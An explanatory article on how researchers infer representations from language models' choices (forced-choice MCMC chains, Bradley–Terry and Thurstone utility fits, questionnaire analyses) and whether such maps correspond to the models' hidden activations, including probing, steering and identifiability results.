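# Linking behaviourally elicited representations in language models to their neural activations

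## What is a behaviourally elicited representation?

A behaviourally elicited representation is a structure that researchers infer solely from a language model's outputs over many trials. It can be a probability distribution, a table of similarities between words, or a scale that ranks outcomes from worst to best.

For example, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, offered pairs of gambles to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight Google model. Every gamble paid nothing, 50 dollars or 100 dollars, and the gambles differed only in the probabilities of those three payments. The model answered "A" or "B". The next trial paired the gamble it chose with a new random one, and the prompt contained no record of earlier choices. Because the three probabilities sum to one, each gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle. After 3,000 choices, the researchers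 had a map of the triangle that showed where the model's preference was strongest.

That map was built from the model's answers alone, without examining the inside of the network. The network might compute how attractive each gamble is and pick the better one, or it might apply a few crude rules that together happen to resemble a taste for risk. Before we can properly ask what in the network, if anything, the map describes, we need to know how the network gets from the prompt to the letter "A".

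### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and it writes longer answers by repeating this step. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers.

The model first looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, each vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 42 layers (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026, *From Associations to Activations*). Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of its starting values and all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position a hidden state.

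Each layer makes two updates. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then adds in a mixture of information from those positions according to the weights. This is how a percentage near the start of a gamble prompt can affect the end of the prompt, where the answer is due. The other update comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are what interpretability researchers usually mean by neurons. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer n computes (leaving out a rescaling step):

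h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

hₙ = h′ₙ + MLPₙ(h′ₙ)

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(A) = exp(z_A/T) / Σ exp(z/T), where z_A is the logit for token "A", T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The program then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths's group set T to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The same pair of gambles can therefore get "A" on one run and "B" on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of a preference.

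The activations therefore determine how likely each answer is, and a random draw determines which one appears. Whether "A" scores higher than "B" depends on which side of a fixed plane the last hidden state falls. This plane separates only the two letters, and the experimenters shuffled which gamble appeared under each, so being on the "A" side cannot by itself be a preference for risk. If the network has anything like a preference, that preference must be present before the network converts it into a letter.

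### Reading and changing activations

An activation is any number that the network computes while processing an input. Activations differ from weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with a few extra lines of code that record activations or alter them before the computation continues. This can be done at any token position and at almost any step, including after the initial lookup, after each attention or MLP block, at a single head or neuron, or at the logits. Most studies work on the residual stream, because every block reads from it and adds to it. In Gemma-2-9B, this is about 150,000 numbers per token, or some 15 million for a hundred-token prompt. If a model is available only through an online service, researchers generally get its answers but not its hidden states.

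A linear probe, one of three tools that recur in this work, is a simple statistical model that predicts a label or a score from activations. Researchers collect hidden states h from many prompts, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes close to the known score, and test the result on held-out prompts. If the prediction succeeds, they call the information decodable. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether any later layer uses the information.

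Steering is an intervention in which the researcher replaces the hidden state h with h + αv while the model runs, then compares the answers with those of the unsteered model. Here v is a direction (a fixed vector in the space of activations) and α sets the strength of the intervention. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

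A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it after the kind of text on which it is most active. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labels for the quantity being studied, but researchers still have to interpret its features.

### An inference from psychology

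Psychologists were drawing maps from people's choices long before language models existed. They cannot observe a mental representation, so they reconstruct it from patterns of judgement. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic procedure. The experimenter asks people how similar two colours are, repeats this for many pairs, and records the answers in a table. Multidimensional scaling then places the colours as points, with similar colours close together, and the points form the familiar colour wheel. The wheel accounts for the participants' judgements, but they need not have it in mind. Musical tones give a helix, because people hear notes an octave apart as alike. GPT-3's ratings of tones also give a helix, although the model learned from text.

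In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) applied a related method to GPT-4, repeatedly asking it which of two colour codes better matched a strawberry, a lemon or grass. A practical reason for relying on behaviour was that the internals of proprietary models are often inaccessible, and they presented the approach as a complement to probing. The gambling study a year later used the same kind of repeated choice, but on a model with open weights.

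Ku and colleagues place methods for eliciting representations from behaviour within a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. Similarity judgements and choices yield hypotheses about representations and procedures, while activations belong with the physical parts. A hypothesis about representations and procedures can be good even when nobody knows how the physical parts carry them out, as was the case in psychology for most of its history.

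A known weakness of the inference is that some of a map's structure may come from the method used to draw it. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break rules that any distance must obey, such as the rule that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Multidimensional scaling will still produce a map from such judgements, and with human subjects there is rarely a way to check whether the method has added structure.

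Researchers can observe both the behaviour and the internal states of an open-weight language model, which they cannot do with a person. Schiekiera and colleagues use this access to build one table of word similarities from a model's answers and another from its hidden states, then measure how closely the two agree. This agreement is a correlation and does not establish that the hidden states produced the answers.

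### Three meanings of "representation"

Part of the difficulty is the word "representation". In the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) complains that machine learning uses it for practically anything between a network's input and its output. In the gambling case, the word can cover three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the map compactly summarises 3,000 answers and helps to predict further ones. A stronger claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict a gamble's height on the map from the hidden state for that gamble. The strongest claim is that the network contains an internal state that it uses to produce the choice. If so, altering the state should change the choice in the way we would expect from its supposed content.

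Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for the strongest claim. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour in relation to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z), the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about R. The first condition is easy to meet. A paper map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets, because people use it to find their way and do nothing with the information about the ink. A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about a feature, but not whether the model uses that information.

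Yetman's account covers states that track how things are and sets aside states that specify what to aim for. A taste for risk looks more like the latter. The account fits the gambling case better if we look for a representation of how attractive the particular gamble in the prompt is. This also makes the search more modest. On any one trial the network processes two gambles, never the whole triangle, so the activations need not contain the map at any moment. They hold at most the heights of two points, and whatever determines those heights may be in the weights.

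A map can accurately summarise a model's behaviour even if the model's activations don't encode what the map shows. For example, a model that always answers "A" would keep the old gamble about half the time, whatever the odds, because the experimenters shuffle the order. Its 3,000 answers would still yield a map, nearly flat with a few accidental bumps, that correctly showed the model to be indifferent between gambles. But its activations would not encode attractiveness, and a probe that learned the bumps from one run would fail on the map from another. A less extreme model might favour the larger chance of 100 dollars in some pairs and avoid the larger chance of nothing in others. Its map would have hills even if the network only compared percentages and never computed a value for a gamble. Whether a linear probe could recover the map's heights would depend on how closely they followed from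 quantities in the hidden state.

Information can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting its behaviour. A gamble's height on the map is a function of three percentages given in the prompt, so a probe may predict it just from the model's encoding of those percentages. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report an example from a related problem. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fallen share they have not sold, and less after a loss they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model in the gambling study, the researchers computed a direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of open and settled cases. The direction also separated the two kinds of case in new prompts. They then steered along it, at five strengths including one in the reverse direction, while the model answered 648 prompts that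 asked for a wager or investment amount and a level of risk. The median change was zero for both answers at every strength.

This doesn't prove that the network ignores whether a loss is settled. Walsh and Barkett steered along only one direction, at one layer and one token position, and that direction may have been a poor way to change the model's behaviour. In a side test, steering along a closely related direction hardly changed how the model classified the cases when it had to label them outright. But the experiment does show that we can't infer that the model acts on this information just because a probe can read it.

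A direction that changes a model's choices does not necessarily represent a "risk preference". Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions from the decisions of four open-weight models in two gambling tasks, one with cards and one with balloons. Steering along these directions shifted behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task. However, only 7 per cent of the effect remained when a direction built from one task was applied to the other, and steering barely changed the models' answers to questionnaires about risk and personality. The directions therefore seem to represent something largely specific to one task.

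In the gambling study, Zhu and colleagues also fitted the heights of the map to the model's activations and used the result to steer its choices. They still list as a limitation that the field needs theoretical and interpretability research to tie representations elicited from behaviour more concretely to "their corresponding neural activations". A direction can predict the map, and can shift choices when added at high strength, even if the unsteered model doesn't rely on it. The phrase "their corresponding" implies that such activations exist, but the research would also have to show that.

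## How is a representation recovered from a model's choices?

Suppose we want to know which colours GPT-4 associates with the word "strawberry". We can treat the answer as a probability distribution p(x|c), where c is the object and x is a colour, described by three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. There are more than three million such colours, too many to ask about individually. We could ask the model to describe the whole distribution, but the result would depend on its ability to report on itself.

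Psychologists have the same problem when they study people. In 2007 Sanborn and Griffiths addressed it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution nobody can compute directly. They had a human participant make one of the algorithm's decisions. In the 2024 colour study, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 make that decision, and the gambling study later used the same kind of chain.

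### A chain of forced choices

The chain starts from an arbitrary colour, the current item. A program proposes a second colour. In the colour study, 90 per cent of the proposals were small random steps away from the current colour, and the rest came from anywhere in the colour space, which let the chain jump between distant regions. The model sees the two colour codes in random order, as options A and B, and has to name the one that better matches a strawberry. The program records the chosen colour, even if it is the same as before, and uses it as the current item in the next round. A colour that the model chooses over most alternatives therefore appears many times in the record, which is the sample researchers use to draw the map.

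For the frequencies in this record to match p, the model has to choose in a particular way. The probability that it accepts the new colour must be

A = p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

This is the Barker rule, which comes from a 1965 physics simulation. If the current colour has p = 0.3 and the proposed colour has p = 0.6, the model should accept the proposed colour with probability 0.6/(0.3 + 0.6), or 2/3. If the two colours were swapped, it should accept with probability 1/3.

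To see why this works, imagine a great many chains running at once, spread over the colours exactly in proportion to p. A share of 0.3 sits at the first colour and 0.6 at the second. When the program proposes the switch, 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 go from the first to the second, and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 go back. The two flows cancel, so the shares stay as they were. The general condition is called detailed balance:

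p(x) q(x′|x) A(x′|x) = p(x′) q(x|x′) A(x|x′)

Here q(x′|x) is the probability that the program proposes x′ when the chain is at x. If proposals are symmetric, so that q(x′|x) = q(x|x′), the Barker rule makes both sides equal for every pair of colours. A chain that can reach every colour will then settle into the distribution p wherever it started. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two values (60 and 30 would also give 2/3), so it works without knowing the sum of all the values.

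### What the chain assumes about the model

The experimenter can make the proposals symmetric, but can't make the model follow the Barker rule. When one colour is twice as probable as the other, the rule requires the model to pick it two times out of three. A participant who wanted to give the best answer would pick it every time.

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) gives a less peculiar account of the chooser. In this account, each option has a fixed utility ℓ, and the chooser adds random noise to each utility and picks the option with the higher total. With a standard choice of noise distribution, the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 is 1/(1 + exp(−γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))), where γ is large when the noise is small. If ℓ is the logarithm of p, the chain still converges, but to a distribution proportional to p^γ instead of p.

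With γ = 2, the model in our example would accept the better colour 80 per cent of the time, since 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8, and the resulting map would have sharper peaks. As γ grows further, the chain becomes a search for the single best colour. We can't infer γ from the choices alone, because a sharply peaked p with noisy choices produces the same record as a flatter p with more consistent choices.

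In a language model, the temperature setting has the same effect as γ. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the logits for "A" and "B", so the chain samples from roughly the square of the original distribution. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, which is a sensible convention but doesn't show that the model's answer probabilities are in the ratio p(new) to p(old). *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) describes a way to avoid assuming this. The program offers the model a bet on the new candidate and accepts the candidate if the model takes the bet. The model then has to give only a definite yes or no, so its answer probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

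### The colour study

Zhu and colleagues tested four ways of eliciting colours for six objects. In direct prompting, GPT-4 wrote a colour code for the object. In direct sampling, it answered "yes" or "no" to whether a random colour matched the object. The third method was the chain of forced choices. The fourth, Gibbs sampling, hid one of the three numbers in a colour code and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, then moved on to the next number. Each of the three sampling methods ran four times for 500 iterations, which gave 2,000 samples per object.

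The researchers compared the results with human data that Harrison and colleagues had collected for the same words. They divided the colour space into 1,800 bins, estimated the probability in each bin, and computed the Hellinger distance between GPT-4's distribution and the human one. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Forced-choice chain | Gibbs sampling |
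|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The forced-choice chain came closest to the human data for four of the six objects, and the study concludes that the adaptive methods (the chain and Gibbs sampling) work better than the static ones. But even the smallest distance for each object was between 0.80 and 0.98, far from a match.

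Part of this gap probably comes from the measurement. Each distance is based on a single chain of 500 samples spread over 1,800 bins, so even two runs of the same chain would overlap imperfectly. The human data are also unusually concentrated. Participants adjusted one colour dimension at a time with a slider, and the experimenters passed the average of several people's settings to the next round. Harrison and colleagues show that such averaging reduces noise and pushes samples towards the most typical colour. GPT-4's distribution could therefore differ from the human one even if its representation of a strawberry matched people's.

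Using human data as the standard has a more basic problem. If GPT-4's colour associations really differ from ours, the most accurate method would give a large distance, and a method that gave a smaller one might be distorting them. Comparing the methods with each other is more informative. If all four recovered the same p(x|c), they would be about equally far from the human data, apart from sampling error, but for lavender the distances range from 0.81 to 1.00. At least some of the methods must therefore be measuring something besides a distribution that GPT-4 holds for the word. We can't check GPT-4's activations to find out which, because the researchers didn't have access to them.

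A later study, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, got better results with colours. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 235B patches of colour instead of numerical codes. The model's forced choices led to the expected region of colour space for all eight words tested, including saturated yellow for "lemon" and light purple for "lavender". They then applied the method to generated pictures, varying ten features such as smiling or eyeglasses, and asked four models which of two pictures looked more trustworthy, more expensive or easier to sit on.

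The chains did not always converge, and a map from chains that haven't converged still depends partly on where they started. A common check, the statistic R̂, compares the variation between chains started from different places with the variation within each chain. It should fall to about 1.1 or below. For judgements of art, the median R̂ was 1.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.06 for GPT-5.4, but about 1.6 for Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Flash.

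### Fitting a utility to each option

Chains are useful when the options form a continuous space. For a list of separate outcomes, researchers usually compare many pairs and fit a number to each outcome. The simplest version is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Cherep and colleagues point out that this is the Barker rule in another form. If we set p(x) proportional to exp(u(x)), the two formulas give the same probability. Running a chain and fitting a utility therefore rely on the same assumption about how the model chooses, although they use different comparisons.

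Suppose a language model chooses between pairs of three outcomes, which are receiving 10 dollars, a kayak or a horse. It picks the kayak over the money in two thirds of trials, and the horse over the kayak in two thirds. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a utility difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Only differences count, so we can set the money at 0, which puts the kayak at 0.69 and the horse at 1.39. The language model should then choose the horse over the money with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time. If it does, a single scale describes all three comparisons. If it instead prefers the money to the horse in two thirds of trials, its preferences are circular. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although the observed rate is two thirds in each.

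Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a related model due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The variances allow for outcomes about which the model is inconsistent. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time. With variances of 4, the same difference gives only 64 per cent.

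The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, an algorithm selected the next comparisons, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

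A single scale fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options had circular preferences. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels for the options and different wordings of the question. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and trained probes to look for the utilities in the models' hidden states.

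Some of the conclusions are quite indirect inferences from the models' answers. To compare human lives across countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people in each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country were worth one life in another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That figure has practical significance only if the fitted curves also describe what the model does in other settings.

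### How much depends on the question

A forced choice produces a preference even when the model has none to report. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with prompts that allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers. When asked for stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Forced answers are not necessarily random, since a person who calls two jobs equally good may still lean towards one when pressed. But the fitted scale shows the same kind of number for a firm preference and for a slight lean that appears only under pressure.

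The order of the options can matter even more. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinion texts, then asked multiple-choice questions about how much they agreed with various statements. In most cases, reversing the order of the answers also reversed the direction in which agreement appeared to change with the training mixture. Mazeika and colleagues present every pair in both orders and pool the answers. This keeps the order bias out of the ranking, but a model that always answers "A" still appears indifferent, as it would have in the gambling study.

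Changing the kind of question is a harder test of consistency than changing the wording. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that estimate what a particular user would want. One prompt asks for the most the user would pay for an item. Another gives two items with prices and asks how far the second price would have to change for the user to have no preference between them. If a model estimates that the user would pay at most 900 dollars for one laptop and 700 for another, its answer to the second prompt should leave the first laptop costing 200 dollars more. The study found that models' judgements are not consistent in this way.

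A model's choices may also reflect more than one scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analyses choices such as which of two jokes is funnier, under prompts that sometimes cast the model as a professional comedian. It reports that several orderings predicted the choices better than one did.

These results are compatible with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*. Its outcomes include both catastrophes and small gifts, and almost any wording will rank the catastrophes last. Correlations can stay high across such a wide range even when the order of neighbouring outcomes changes substantially.

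### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

A fitted utility scale might stay the same however the question is worded and still describe only how the model answers questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the scale also applies to free-text answers, but the model is still picking a favourite from a set.

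Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved. The utilities predicted the models' choices on held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.889.

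Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Within each pair of entries, the researchers changed only that outcome, taking one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

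Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Wider gaps in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. Entries written for a competition that could save 1,000 lives were no better than those written for a competition with nothing at stake.

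The other experiments make it unlikely that this null result arose because the judges can't detect better work or because the models were already doing their best. Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable gain in 25 of 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Linking success to a harmful cause lowered the win rate to 40.5 per cent against a prompt with no cause, so the promised outcome can influence the writing. But it made no detectable difference whether the outcome was high or low in the model's own ranking.

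Zhou and Ackerman infer that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model in other settings. This is fair for the tasks they tried, although the interval doesn't rule out a small effect and they didn't test the most capable models of the time. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted models' advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The utilities therefore still have meaning, since they seem to predict what a model will favour when it has to choose. Anyone looking for them in the activations should start with the moment when the model compares options, because there is little reason to expect them to affect the model while it translates a paragraph.

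### A shared component in questionnaire answers

Questionnaires raise a different problem. Psychologists developed them to measure traits such as empathy or anxiety in people, and a model's score may not measure the same trait. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and derived a score for each questionnaire from each model's answers. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model.

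One component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the next for 12.0 per cent. The first component correlated strongly with questionnaires on different subjects, including empathy, mindfulness, difficulty in regulating emotions and the need for definite answers. Two models that score differently on an empathy scale may therefore differ mainly in a general habit of answering questionnaires.

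The researchers interpret the main component as partly reflecting how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. Some evidence comes from a second prompt, which told the models to answer as a typical human. If the models disagree because some claim to have feelings and others don't, this instruction should reduce disagreement on items about feelings. The researchers scored each model on the items where disagreement shrank the most, and this score correlated with the main component at 0.864.

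Three psychology students also rated the content of items without seeing any model's answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and the second tendency was stronger. Six rated properties together explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how closely items tracked the component. These results support the interpretation, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

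This component describes differences between models. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score and Command-R7B, a small model from Cohere, had the highest, but these scores do not show that either model has a corresponding internal variable for a search of its network to find. Height and weight, for example, vary together across a population without any one person containing a "size" quantity that sets both. Even if every model had such a variable, the component would not show whether it was a readiness to claim experiences, a habit of giving agreeable answers, or several separate habits that training tends to produce together.

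### What a fit to behaviour can claim

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, are unusually explicit about what can and can't be inferred from choices. They gave four models, including two versions of GPT-5, descriptions of patients and asked them to decide that the patient has the disease, decide that the patient doesn't, or defer. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability of disease. They used the decisions and probabilities together to estimate the relative weight each model appeared to give to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

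The absolute size of these costs can't be recovered, because doubling every cost and doubling the noise in the model's choices leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Only the ratios are meaningful, and they depend on the probabilities the model uses. Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model diagnoses illness in a patient to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of disease. For this to minimise the expected cost, a missed illness must cost at least four times as much as a false alarm. If the model was actually using an estimate of 50 per cent, the two errors could cost the same. Varying the stated probabilities in several ways barely changed the estimated ratios, which suggests that modest errors in the probabilities are not a serious problem here.

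Yamin and colleagues found that costs estimated from the models' behaviour described the models better than the costs the models gave when asked. The stated costs implied the right decision in 24 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the form of the question, while the estimated costs did so in 61 to 82 per cent.

The inferred costs changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a probability of disease to the decision prompt, the models deferred less and the implied cost of deferral rose, even when the probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation. A decision-maker with fixed costs would have no reason to change its decisions when given its own estimate. The researchers also tried to predict how much an accurate probability would improve the decisions, assuming that the costs stayed the same. Their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual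 improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, but the improvements they were predicting were measured on those same decisions.

They state that the method describes observable behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. An estimated cost ratio of 4 would fit both a network that computes expected costs and one that simply classifies a patient as ill whenever its estimated probability of illness exceeds 20 per cent.

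## Can models behave alike and have different activations?

If computing expected costs and applying a threshold give the same diagnoses, testing more patients would not tell us which one a network does. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Something inside a model is identifiable if the observable data determine it, perhaps up to a harmless change such as a change of units. Whether a language model's activations are identifiable from its behaviour depends on how precisely we compare behaviour and which layer we look at.

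### What equal probabilities determine

The clearest results concern the last step of the computation. Let f(x) be the final hidden state for a prompt x, and let g(y) be the output vector of token y, a list of weights of the same length. The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), so the softmax function at a temperature of 1 gives

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Suppose a second model, with hidden states f′ and output vectors g′, gives every token exactly the same probability as the first model does after every prompt. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established theorem that, in this case, f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all prompts.

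The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀. Equal probabilities have equal ratios, so for every token y

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If the hidden state has M dimensions, we need M tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. These tokens give M equations for the M entries of f(x), and solving them yields A. The theorem therefore requires the hidden states and the difference vectors to each span all M dimensions, which is called a diversity condition. A model can meet this condition only if it has more tokens than dimensions, as GPT-2 easily does with about 50,000 tokens.

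A linear probe that works on one of these models also works on the other, once we convert its weights from w to Aᵀw. But the similarity between two words can differ between the models. Suppose the hidden states for two words are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0. Now multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every output vector by 3. All the probabilities stay the same, but the hidden states are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two models that behave identically can therefore produce different tables of word similarities when the tables are built from hidden states, as Schiekiera and colleagues' was.

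Forced choices give far less information than the theorem assumes. For a prompt x, the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on a single number, f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)). In Gemma-2-9B, knowing these odds exactly would constrain one of the 3,584 dimensions of the final hidden state for that prompt.

### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even when two models' probabilities are arbitrarily close, their hidden states can be far from linearly related. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over prompts of Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)), which is zero only when the probabilities match. The standard training loss for language models equals a KL divergence plus a constant.

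A version with four tokens in two dimensions shows how their construction works. In the original model, the output vectors all have length r. "Cat" points to 0 degrees, "dog" to 90, "car" to 180 and "bus" to 270. Each token has one prompt, whose hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as the token's output vector. The swapped model is the same except that "dog" and "car" exchange output vectors, and their prompts exchange hidden states.

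No linear map turns the swapped hidden states into the original ones, because a linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. The hidden states for "cat" and "dog" are opposite in the swapped model, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but at right angles in the original model, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

After the "cat" prompt, both models give "cat" a logit of r and "bus" a logit of 0. The original model gives "dog" 0 and "car" −r, while the swapped model gives "dog" −r and "car" 0. The other prompts follow the same pattern, so the KL divergence is r(1 − e⁻ʳ)/(eʳ + 2 + e⁻ʳ) for every prompt.

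| Length r | Probability of the preferred token | KL divergence | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.124 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14.1 |

Both models prefer the same token after every prompt, whatever the value of r, so a researcher can distinguish them only by the probabilities of unlikely tokens. At r = 10, the original model writes "dog" after the "cat" prompt about once in 22,000 samples and "car" about once in 485 million. A sample of 3,000 choices, as in the gambling study, would probably contain neither. A researcher who could see all the probabilities could distinguish the models with one prompt.

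Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations. The cluster of truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well while assigning different probabilities.

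### Stricter ways to compare behaviour

The last column of the table gives the logit distance, which is the root mean square difference between the two models' logits after shifting each model's logits to have a mean of zero. It grows as the KL divergence shrinks. This is possible because the logit distance weights all tokens equally, whereas KL divergence gives little weight to a token to which both models assign very low probability, even if one model's probability is thousands of times lower than the other's.

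This suggests that the problem is partly how behavioural similarity is measured. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between models, based on how much differences in log-probability vary across prompts and tokens. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representations. This bound is weak for large models. With 3,584 dimensions, it excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.00014. It also excluded nothing for the image classifiers.

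*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small logit distance also guarantees that the final representations are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives some guarantee too if every token has a probability of at least τ, but it only bounds the squared logit distance by 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

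They also tested how this affects probes. They trained a "teacher" network on pictures of birds, labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained "student" networks to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Students that minimised KL divergence classified birds as well as the teacher (0.93 accuracy against 0.91). But linear probes for the attribute were only 0.06 accurate on these students, compared with 0.92 on the teacher and 0.03 for guessing. On students that matched the teacher's logits, the probes reached 0.72 to 0.75.

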